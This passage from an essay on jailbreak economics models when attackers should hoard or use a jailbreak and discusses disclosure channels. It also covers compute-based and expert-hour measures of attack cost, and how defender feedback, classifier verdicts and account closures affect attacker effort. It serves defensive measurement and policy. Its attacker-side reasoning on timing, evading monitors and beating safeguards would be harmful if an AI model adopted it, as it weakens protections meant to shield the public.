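The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it would then be worth. Early on, the gain from better models may outweigh the risk of losing the jailbreak. As d grows, the proportional gain from one more month shrinks, since it equals 1/(t + d), while the proportional loss stays at (ln 2)/h. The two are equal when

d = h/ln 2 − t.

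A jailbreak with a half-life of h months lasts h/ln 2 months on average, and the best delay before using it is that average life minus one doubling time. If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

The essay sets t to 4.3 months, the time it recently took for the length of tasks that AI models can complete to double. The figure comes from METR, an organisation that measures this length. With this value, the formula gives the following results.

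| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

The formula's result depends heavily on the half-life, which the essay does not estimate from data on real jailbreaks. The only empirical lifetime it gives is RAND's median of about five years for software exploits. Under the formula, an attacker whose jailbreak lasted 6.9 years on average should wait six and a half years. Few attackers would plan that far ahead, and a jailbreak is unlikely to survive that many generations of models.

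The results also depend on an attack's value rising by the same amount each time capability doubles, for example from $100 today to $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The author concedes that value may grow faster or slower than this. If value instead doubles whenever capability does, an attacker should wait forever when the jailbreak's half-life is above 4.3 months and use it immediately when the half-life is shorter. If value stops growing after the first doubling, perhaps because the AI model can already do everything a fraudster needs, even a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life is worth saving for only 4.3 months.

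A smooth half-life doesn't describe jailbreaks failing on new models very well, because those failures happen when a developer releases a model. Suppose each release doubles capability. A saved jailbreak with a 50% chance of working on the next model is then worth 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as today, before counting the risk of a fix in the meantime. Saving it for the next release is therefore better than using it now only if the chance is above 50%. The essay notes that very common jailbreaks sometimes work on new models, but those are the ones other people are most likely to find and report.

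In the model, the attacker must also choose between using a jailbreak now and saving it for later, although many attackers could do both. The jailbreak with a 12-month half-life is worth 1.9 if saved and 1 if used now. If using it now has a probability q of ruining it, saving it afterwards still has an expected value of 1.9 × (1 − q). The total is more than 1.9 whenever q is below about 53%, so an attacker who can use the jailbreak quietly has little reason to leave it idle. Holding it back completely makes sense only when the first use would probably expose it, as a large and noisy campaign might.

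An attacker who can easily find another jailbreak has no reason to save one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Hoarding makes more sense against models with few jailbreaks, so a developer with strong safeguards has more reason to worry about hidden ones.

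The essay's author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. The author also argues that many people with the skills to build strong jailbreaks may not be trying yet, because today's models are not useful enough to them. When better models arrive, these people will start, and developers will face attackers whose work they have never seen. Developers who judged the threat by past attacks would then underestimate it, even if nobody had been holding jailbreaks back.

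### Pliny's unpublished jailbreak

In July 2026, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to be withholding a universal jailbreak, a month after claiming one against Anthropic's Fable 5. Pliny had been known for publishing quickly. When OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, Pliny immediately announced a jailbreak on X instead of reporting it privately, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025). OpenAI was offering $500,000 in a red-teaming challenge at the time.

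The difference between the two cases fits the economics. GPT-OSS is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. OpenAI can't add safeguards to copies that people already have, so publishing the jailbreak didn't make it stop working any sooner on those copies. A jailbreak of a model that runs only on the developer's servers may stop working soon after publication.

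Still, the July claim is weak evidence of a stockpile. Outsiders can't test a jailbreak they haven't seen, and claiming to have one is easy and attracts attention. Pliny also differs from the attacker in the model, who gains from misusing the AI and has good reason to keep jailbreaks secret. Someone who wants recognition may withhold a jailbreak to keep it working for later demonstrations, or because publishing it would be dangerous.

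### A place to report jailbreaks

Security researchers have an established process for getting vulnerabilities fixed, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. CERT/CC, a US centre, has taken in such reports since 1988 and coordinated fixes across all the affected companies.

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, argue that people who find jailbreaks have nothing comparable. They say OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss a jailbreak without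 the company's consent, even after it has fixed the jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Nondisclosure agreements can keep a jailbreak working for longer, because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models. A researcher who reports it to one company under such an agreement may not be free to warn the others, so it can continue to work on their models. Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, and a low grade makes their safeguards look better.

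Anthropic has opened a less restrictive channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic, but the company does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to have a similar channel that is open all year and covers other dangers. Under their proposal, NDAs could protect full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want developers to publish their grading criteria and share jailbreak data with each other.

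For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, warn all affected developers at once and pay researchers from a fund the developers support. A first step came in July 2026, when university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC.

The waiting model roughly estimates that if faster reporting cut the half-life of a jailbreak from 12 months to six, the best delay would fall from 13 months to about four, and the expected value from 1.9 to 1.2. With a half-life of three months, attackers would gain nothing by holding jailbreaks back. In response to faster reporting, some attackers would use their jailbreaks sooner, but they would be attacking less capable models, and developers could learn from the attacks.

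All of this assumes developers can fix what people report. Google says that solving such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and prefers feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried Google's buttons and found no way to describe how a jailbreak worked. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes a series of reports about a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. In an alarming number of cases, the company had not fixed the flaw after 90 or 120 days. A publication deadline pressures a slow company, but it also helps attackers if the company misses it. Keeping the full prompts secret, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, would reduce this danger but not remove it, since a general description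 may be enough for a skilled attacker.

A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It would have to compete with other buyers too. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, somebody may sell it on the black market, yet the company's most open reporting channel pays nothing.

The RAND findings raise a further difficulty. When vulnerabilities are plentiful, two people seldom find the same one, and fixing it protects few users because attackers can find another. The same may be true of a model with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. In that case, reporting one helps only if the developer can also block similar ones. When jailbreaks are few, removing one does much more to hinder attackers. A clearinghouse could help developers tell these situations apart by measuring the collision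 rate for jailbreaks, which is how often different people report the same one.

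## Attack success measured against computing spent

Testers can measure how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, even though nobody can count the ones that attackers keep secret. When a program does the searching, much of that work is computing. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other only on the tenth, yet both score a 100% attack success rate if the tester allows ten attempts. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, add that a success rate does not show whether an attack works reliably or works on other models.

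### Counting operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The cost is therefore about

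2 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 250 tokens uses about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs.

The researchers tested three published attacks. A template attack inserts the request into a prewritten prompt that disguises it. In an iterative attack, a second AI model rewrites the prompt after each refusal, so the attacker also needs computing power to run that model. A gradient attack uses the target model's parameters to calculate which changes to the prompt would weaken the model's refusal, and tries 128 candidates at every step. It works directly only on open-weight models. The computing total for each attack also includes running a judge, another AI model that decides whether the answer is harmful.

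With the study's typical text lengths, one step against an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 36 TFLOPs for the template attack and 246 for the gradient attack. The judge accounts for 32 TFLOPs in both cases. A human attacker could read the answers instead of running a judge, so the method overstates the computing required for the attacks that need the least.

### Risk-compute curves

The researchers attacked each of 200 harmful requests up to ten times and stopped as soon as an attack worked. For each limit on the number of attempts, they recorded the share of requests broken and the average computing used per request, including requests that were not broken. Plotting the share broken against the average computing gives a risk-compute curve. A steep curve means that an attacker can break the model with little computing, while a flat one means that more computing gains the attacker little.

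They compared the curves by the average computing spent by the time half of the requests had been broken. The table shows this average in TFLOPs for six of the ten models. The figures in brackets are the success rates after ten steps.

| Model | Gradient attack | Iterative attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 after stage 1 | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
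| Tulu 3 after stage 2 | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 after stage 3 | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Comparisons within the table are safer to rely on than its absolute figures, because the 9.2 TFLOPs it lists for the template attack on the Tulu 3 base model is about a quarter of what the formula gives for a single step.

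### Training that lowers the cost of an attack

Tulu 3 is an open-weight model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The model learned from example answers in stage 1, from comparisons between better and worse answers in stage 2, and from rewards for answers that a program could check in stage 3. The version after stage 1 took the most computing to break, and each later stage reduced the amount needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the comparisons included too few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers may have made the model less likely to refuse.

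The success rates alone show the same decline. Measuring compute adds more information when success rates are close. The template attack succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 94% against a 7-billion-parameter one, but succeeding on half of the requests took 2.8 times as much compute on the larger model. The gradient attack took 20 times as much. By the study's formula, each step took about five times as much compute because the model was bigger, and the attack needed about four times as many steps.

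Safety training also had mixed effects. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B that its developers trained to resist attacks written in ordinary language. The template and iterative attacks needed somewhat more computing to break it than to break the original, but the gradient attack, which produces strings unlike ordinary language, worked better on SafeRL. The computing needed also varied by type of request. With the template attack, succeeding on half of the requests took about five times as much computing for harassment as for cybercrime. A criminal looking for hacking help would therefore need much less computing than the model's average.

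Attacking any of these models took little computing in absolute terms. Running the gradient attack on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. "Not reached" means only that ten steps were too few, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) allowed the same type of attack 250 steps. The study covers small open-weight models without separate safety classifiers, and its attacks were not adapted to particular defences, so its figures can't be applied to the strongest commercial models.

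### Computing or contact with the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) objects to measuring attacks in FLOPs because outsiders usually don't know how many operations a commercial model uses, and because equal amounts of computing can involve very different numbers of requests to the target. Developers limit how fast people can send requests, look for signs of abuse and suspend accounts, so an attacker may care more about how often they contact the target than about computing on their own machine.

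He and colleagues instead compare attacks at the same number of calls to the target model. Against one small model, an attack in which another AI model plans the search succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for random changes to the prompt. Within 100 calls, random changes did better, succeeding on 96.0% of requests compared with 91.5% for the planned search. The planned search is therefore more useful to an attacker whose account may soon be closed, while an attacker who can keep trying would do better with random changes.

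Attackers can also develop an attack on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient attacks on the half-billion-parameter model and tried them on an 8-billion-parameter one, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. Extra computing on the small model soon stopped helping.

### What the success rates for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 hide

Researchers have published success rates for stronger models under large automated attacks. Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. The study first appeared in June 2026, and a revised version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), also covers Fable 5.1.

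| Attack and budget per request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, up to three rounds, keeping the best four prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting, up to 12 rounds in eight parallel attempts | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Persuasive rewording, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Six fixed disguises, each counted separately | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

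An open-weight model without safeguards wrote the attacks, so no human expert took part. The iterative attack covered only some of the subject areas, and these differed between the two models.

A scoring model first picked out apparent successes. Five judge models from five companies then rechecked them, and Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four judges agreed. For the iterative attack on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed just 15.5% of apparent successes, which lowered the success rate from about 49% to 7.66%. The rate also depends on how many judges must agree. For tree search and persuasion combined, the rate for Opus 4.8 is 10.39% if one judge is enough and 1.37% if all five must agree.

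The panel could not recover successes that the first scorer missed, so the measured rates are too low. But the tests left out some of the filters and monitoring that protect the models in normal use, which would lower the rates. Each success is a single harmful answer, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's report that testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable.

The overall rates average over large differences between subjects. Attacks combining tree search and persuasion succeeded on 26.7% of requests about phishing and ransomware for Opus 4.8, compared with close to zero for Fable 5. Fable 5 was the most vulnerable of the three models on misinformation, with an attack success rate of 21.7%.

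The success rates also combine two kinds of protection, declining to reply and replying without giving the attacker what they wanted. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts in these two attacks, and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Among the attempts that received a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often, at 10.13% for Opus 4.8 and 9.74% for Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search came largely from declining to reply. Declining still protects users if attackers can't get around it, but it is little evidence of how the model would behave once it did reply.

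### When dividing cost by success rate misleads

Tree search succeeded on about 5% of requests to Fable 5. If c is the computing used to attack one request and p is the success rate, we can estimate the computing needed per success as c/p, or about 20 times c. This estimate is correct for an attacker who will accept any harmful answer and moves on to a new request after each failure, but it can be badly wrong for someone who needs the answer to one particular request.

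If 1% of requests succeed on the first attempt and 99% never succeed, the success rate is 1%, and c/p implies that a success takes 100 attempts on average. But an attacker with one of the 99% would never succeed, no matter how many times they retried. If instead every request had a 1% chance on each attempt, almost all would succeed within 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries each request once would measure a 1% success rate in both cases.

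Less extreme differences between requests also distort the figure. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of the requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half. The average success rate is 5.05%, so c/p gives about 20 attempts. The true average is (10 + 1,000)/2, or 505 attempts.

Franco's results suggest that real requests differ in this way. Of the 477 tree-search successes against Fable 5 that the study traces by round, 247 came in the first of three rounds. If all requests were equally difficult and each round were equally effective, only about a third would have come in the first round. The easier requests succeeded early, and each later round added fewer successes.

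A request that has resisted many attempts may still break later, though. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, repeatedly attacked GPT-4.1-mini with random changes to each prompt. About 77% of requests broke within 100 attempts and 93% within 1,000. They model the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts as approximately

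k × n^(−α),

where k and α depend on the attack, the model and the judge. They often found α below 1. If α is 0.5, for example, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to reduce the unbroken share to a tenth. For any α of 1 or less, the average number of attempts needed to break a request is infinite, even though every request eventually breaks, because a few extremely hard requests dominate the average. The ratio c/p remains finite and gives no warning of this.

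Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the unbroken share eventually falls faster than this curve. The average is then finite, but it can still be far from c/p. Biroli's estimates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply an average of roughly 400 attempts per request, whereas c/p would give fewer than 20.

A more informative measure is how many requests remain unbroken after each amount of effort. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) reports this with survival curves, the method that Ablon and Bogart applied to software exploits. A request that never broke counts as surviving the whole test. Comparisons between attacks still need equal budgets (*MT-JailBench*, 2026).

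### A cost ratio and a discounted success rate

A developer who adds a defence may mainly want to know how much more effort an attack then takes. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) divide the average effort per request by the success rate (c/p again) and compare the result with that for the same model undefended. Their defence trains a model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before it answers. Across seven attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a success took between 3.1 and 122 times as much effort with the defence as without it.

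The ratio allows comparison of attacks whose effort is measured in different units, such as turns of conversation or rounds of search. But the largest ratio, 122, depends on only two successes in 120 test requests. One more success would have reduced it to about 81. Most of the 122-fold increase comes from the success rate, which fell by a factor of 51, from 86.7% to 1.7%. The additional effort per request accounts for a factor of only 2.4.

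A ratio does not show whether an attack has become expensive in absolute terms, since one cent multiplied by 122 is $1.22. It also does not show how the defence affects ordinary users. One attack succeeded 20.8% of the time against Miah and colleagues' main version, which refused 7.0% of harmless prompts on sensitive topics. Another version they trained cut the attack's success rate to 0.8% but refused 36.7% of such prompts.

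In October 2026, Menon and Cheng proposed a smaller adjustment to the success rate. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/M)²,

where K is the number of extra steps it used and M is the maximum. A success at the first step scores 1, one halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one at the limit scores 0.8. Their reason for the discount is that each extra call to the target gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

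The choice of 0.2 is arbitrary, and it makes the score insensitive to the amount of computing used. An attack that needs 250 steps can lose no more than a fifth of its score, although it may use far more computing than one that works immediately. In Menon and Cheng's tests of an iterative attack on three older models, the discounted score was exactly 80% of the ordinary rate every time, for example 48% instead of 60%. The attack had used its full budget in every case, so the new score added no information about which model was harder to break. They recommend reporting both numbers.

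### When the success rate is the better measure

An attacker who gets only one attempt cares about the chance that it works, not the average amount of computing needed for a success. The same is true of people who misuse a model casually and give up after a refusal. To estimate the harm they might do, a developer needs the success rate of a single attempt and the number of people likely to make one.

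Tree search succeeded 1.7 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, but a single persuasive prompt succeeded 18 times as often. If a million people each sent one prompt of that quality, about 4,200 would get a harmful answer from Fable 5 and about 76,000 would get one from Fable 5.1. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so part of the difference may come from the attacking model.

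Account closures also make the success rate more useful. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the developer closes the account after a failed attempt with probability q. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p / (p + q − pq).

If p is 1% and q is 10%, this chance is about 9%. Without closures, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed. A developer that closes accounts after five suspicious requests should therefore focus mainly on the success rate within five attempts.

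That limit works only if attackers can't easily return. If a new account costs $2 and lasts for five attempts, it adds 40 cents to the cost of each attempt, and an attacker with enough money can continue.

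## Hours of expert work: bug bounties and government tests

The automated attacks in the previous section needed no human expert. When a skilled person searches for a jailbreak, the main resource used is working time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has been recording that time. AISI has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, and developers give its staff access so they can attack the safeguards.

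AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks drew out forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Safeguards had improved when measured by the time testers needed to break them, but not by the share of systems broken.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

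AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. In both tests, an expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the system help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system and over seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

The two times measure slightly different things. On the first system, the red-teamer found and applied an already public attack, so the time excludes the work someone else did to develop it. On the second, the red-teamer had to develop a new one. If that new jailbreak leaked, breaking the second system might also take ten minutes, until the developer blocked it.

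Each figure also comes from a single search, and luck matters a great deal in searching. Suppose finds arrive at a constant rate, with a mean of m hours of work per find. The probability of finding nothing in t hours is then

P = e^(−t/m).

Under this model, one find after seven hours is compatible with a mean search time of about 2 to 280 hours (95% confidence interval). If the two systems were equally hard, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the true ratio of the means could be anywhere from barely above 1 to well over 1,000.

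AISI does not name the two systems or say that the same company made both, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between developers rather than progress over six months.

### Subject, developer and capability

Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this testing, gave more figures in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. The table shows them alongside the first comparison.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
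|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from two developers | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Changing the subject of the request made almost as much difference as six months of progress. A single figure for how long a model takes to jailbreak therefore means little unless the tester states what the jailbreak was for. Davies thinks this is why outsiders get conflicting impressions. A developer's documents may show strong protection against biological misuse, while people on social media quickly get the same model to produce something offensive.

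AISI gives two reasons why protection is so uneven. Some monitors cover only one kind of misuse, so other requests get less scrutiny. Subjects are also easier to guard when few harmless users need the dangerous answers, because the developer can block more without annoying many people. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even within a guarded subject.

More capable models are not much harder to break. AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack a range of models. AISI then compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack, since it may understand a disguised request that a weaker monitor misses. Davies sees a slight upward trend in the same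 data, but credits the large gains to companies' investment in classifiers and special training. A developer that stops investing in these defenses can't count on a more capable model being safer.

Davies said AISI's testers came up with more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and that developers were "a long way from cracking it". Davies also called time a rough metric and said the team was working on better ones.

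### Safeguards against hacking

AISI's results for 2026 mainly concern hacking. Its red-teamers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks that take the model many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

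Six hours for GPT-5.5 is slightly less than the seven hours of the earlier biological test, but this doesn't mean that safeguards had got worse, because hacking is harder to guard against than biological misuse. Security professionals do many of the same things as criminals. On deliberately difficult test sets, the monitoring system for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, caught 94.8% of dangerous biological exchanges but only 80.6% of dangerous hacking ones, so the share it missed was almost four times as large for hacking.

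AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its release in July 2026. After each round, OpenAI changed the safeguards in response to AISI's reports, so each new round in effect tested the whole repaired system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round. Many took only hours to develop, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact.

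Several finds are better evidence than one. If AISI had found three jailbreaks, each after six hours, the constant-rate model would give a mean search time between about 2.5 and 29 hours, a much narrower range than one search gives.

Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. The system card does not report that AISI tested these final fixes, and AISI expected further work to find similar jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

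OpenAI also reported that the new safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. This increase may stop many casual attackers, but it does not show that an expert needs ten times as long to bypass the safeguards. AISI's results suggest that experts could still do so in hours.

### Why one reusable jailbreak matters so much

A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that the attacker's cost would rise exponentially if each exchange needed its own jailbreak.

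Suppose an attack needs 100 exchanges and each has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance of completing all 100 without a block is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so an attacker who has to start over after every block would need about 38,000 full attempts on average. An attacker who can retry a blocked exchange would need only 100/0.9, or about 111 exchanges on average.

The effort required therefore grows exponentially with the length of the attack only if the developer can make a single block end the whole attempt, for example by closing the account and preventing the attacker from resuming elsewhere. Otherwise it grows in proportion to the attack's length. A universal jailbreak avoids both kinds of growth because one discovery covers every exchange.

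### GPT-6 Astra and the end of a series

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserved. For hacking, it used ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks. The result is better than GPT-5.6's, but nobody can calculate a minimum cost from it because the card does not give the hours the four organisations spent.

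OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing, and the ones for hacking no longer produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. OpenAI's own search, which used privileged information about the safeguards and a lot of compute, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added fixes and says it is still testing them.

Rerunning old jailbreaks shows whether the developer has fixed them, but reveals little about how much work it takes to find a new one. OpenAI's static set of adversarial hacking prompts has a similar limitation. Astra refused 91.5% of them without its external safeguards, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models. But OpenAI had its attacking models write the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts the earlier GPT models at a disadvantage. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in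 Astra's training, so Astra did not improve just by memorising known attacks.

The card's section on jailbreak testing does not mention AISI. In the same month, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Government testers can measure how much expert work a jailbreak takes before release only if developers give them access. If developers use different testers and criteria for each model, it is also hard to tell whether the amount of work is rising.

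### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic has used bug bounties to try to measure how much expert work a jailbreak takes. Its classifiers for Fable 5 extend earlier systems, including the Constitutional Classifiers, which Davies's team at AISI had attacked and helped fix. Before launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran an external bounty in which people spent over 1,000 hours attacking the model's safeguards against hacking without finding a universal jailbreak.

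SC Media, covering the same launch, reported in a subheading that more than 1,000 hours of red-teaming had produced "a handful of successful jailbreaks". Both statements can be true if the successes were narrow. The Hacker News described a universal jailbreak as a prompt or surrounding software that removes the safeguards wholesale, which is a demanding standard.

The constant-rate model turns the failed search into a lower bound. To find the smallest mean that is still plausible, set the probability of finding nothing in 1,000 hours to 5%:

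e^(−1,000/m) = 0.05, so m = 1,000/ln 20.

Since ln 20 is about 3, m is about 333 hours. If the true mean were lower, 1,000 hours of searching would have had a better than 95% chance of producing at least one find. This is the same rule of three that gave a minimum cost when every automated attempt failed. It sets no upper limit, because finding nothing in 1,000 hours is also consistent with a true mean of 10,000 hours.

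333 hours is more than eight 40-hour weeks of work and would cost $33,300 at an assumed $100 an hour. Anthropic says its goal is to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks.

Some of this resistance comes from blocking broadly. At launch, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, including many from legitimate scientists. An attacker therefore had to hide the subject itself, which is harder than disguising a dangerous question as an innocent one about the same subject. Over 95% of sessions never triggered this switch, but biologists would have triggered it far more often than most users.

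### Why an expert may still need only hours

The tests behind the 333 hours for Fable 5 and AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5 differ in too many ways to show that Fable 5 takes more than 50 times as much work to break. According to Anthropic, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 "within a brief initial testing window", although it had not completed one.

The participants' skill affects the estimate most. The bound of 333 hours is an average for everyone who took part, and a few of them may have been far better than the rest. People as skilled as AISI's need seven hours on average. If only 10 of the 1,000 hours came from such people, and nobody else had any chance, the probability of no find would be e^(−10/7), or 24%, so the result would not be surprising. The table shows the lower bound for experts under different assumptions about their share of the work.

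| Expert share of the 1,000 hours | Expert hours | Lower bound on an expert's mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3 hours |
| 5% | 50 | 17 hours |
| 20% | 200 | 67 hours |
| 100% | 1,000 | 333 hours |

Anthropic's launch announcement does not give the number of participants or their experience, so readers can't tell which row applies.

How people divide the hours also matters, because attackers learn how a system behaves as they go. The constant-rate model leaves this out and treats 100 people working for 10 hours each as equal to one person working for 1,000. If finding a jailbreak takes one person 40 hours of learning, 100 people who each give up after 10 hours will never find one, while one persistent attacker would succeed within a week. Members of a criminal group could also share what they learn, whereas bounty hunters competing for a reward have a reason not to.

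Government testers have already done much of that learning when they start. Davies's team had been attacking leading models for two years, and OpenAI says its regular red-teamers carry knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. Six hours is therefore closer to the time an experienced team needs for its next jailbreak than to the time it needed for its first. Dullien made the same distinction for browser exploits. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts.

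AISI's testers also get information and access that attackers don't have. In the GPT-5.6 tests, they could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the safety monitor's reasoning and each classifier's verdict as they worked. For earlier tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company also provided versions of its models without certain guardrails, and switched off some protections so that AISI could attack the others separately.

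In the earlier example of three monitors, feedback like this cut the work from about 1,000 attempts to 30, because the attacker could beat the monitors one at a time. If each attempt took the same time, a jailbreak that took six hours with feedback would take 200 hours without it. Ordinary attackers also risk losing their accounts. AISI's times may therefore greatly understate how long the same experts would need as ordinary customers. Developers still have good reason to grant the access, because finding weaknesses quickly lets them fix more before launch.

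Finally, testers count different things as a universal jailbreak. For GPT-5.5, the jailbreak worked on every request in OpenAI's set. In private red-teaming of GPT-5.6, a jailbreak first had to produce forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks. The outside organisations that tested Fable 5 looked for a jailbreak that worked on long, multi-step tasks. Under a stricter definition, testers find fewer universal jailbreaks and take longer on average to find one, even if the safeguards are identical. Anthropic has since proposed scoring breadth on a scale, which would let testers report partial successes that a yes-or-no definition leaves out.

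### When an unclaimed reward shows a high cost

Schechter treated an unclaimed reward as a sign that finding a software flaw costs more than the reward. The same inference holds for jailbreaks only if capable people know about the offer, are allowed to take part and expect to be paid.

Let R be the reward, q the probability that the developer accepts the find and pays, w the value of an hour of the searcher's time, and m the mean number of hours needed. Searching is worthwhile on average if

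q × R > w × m.

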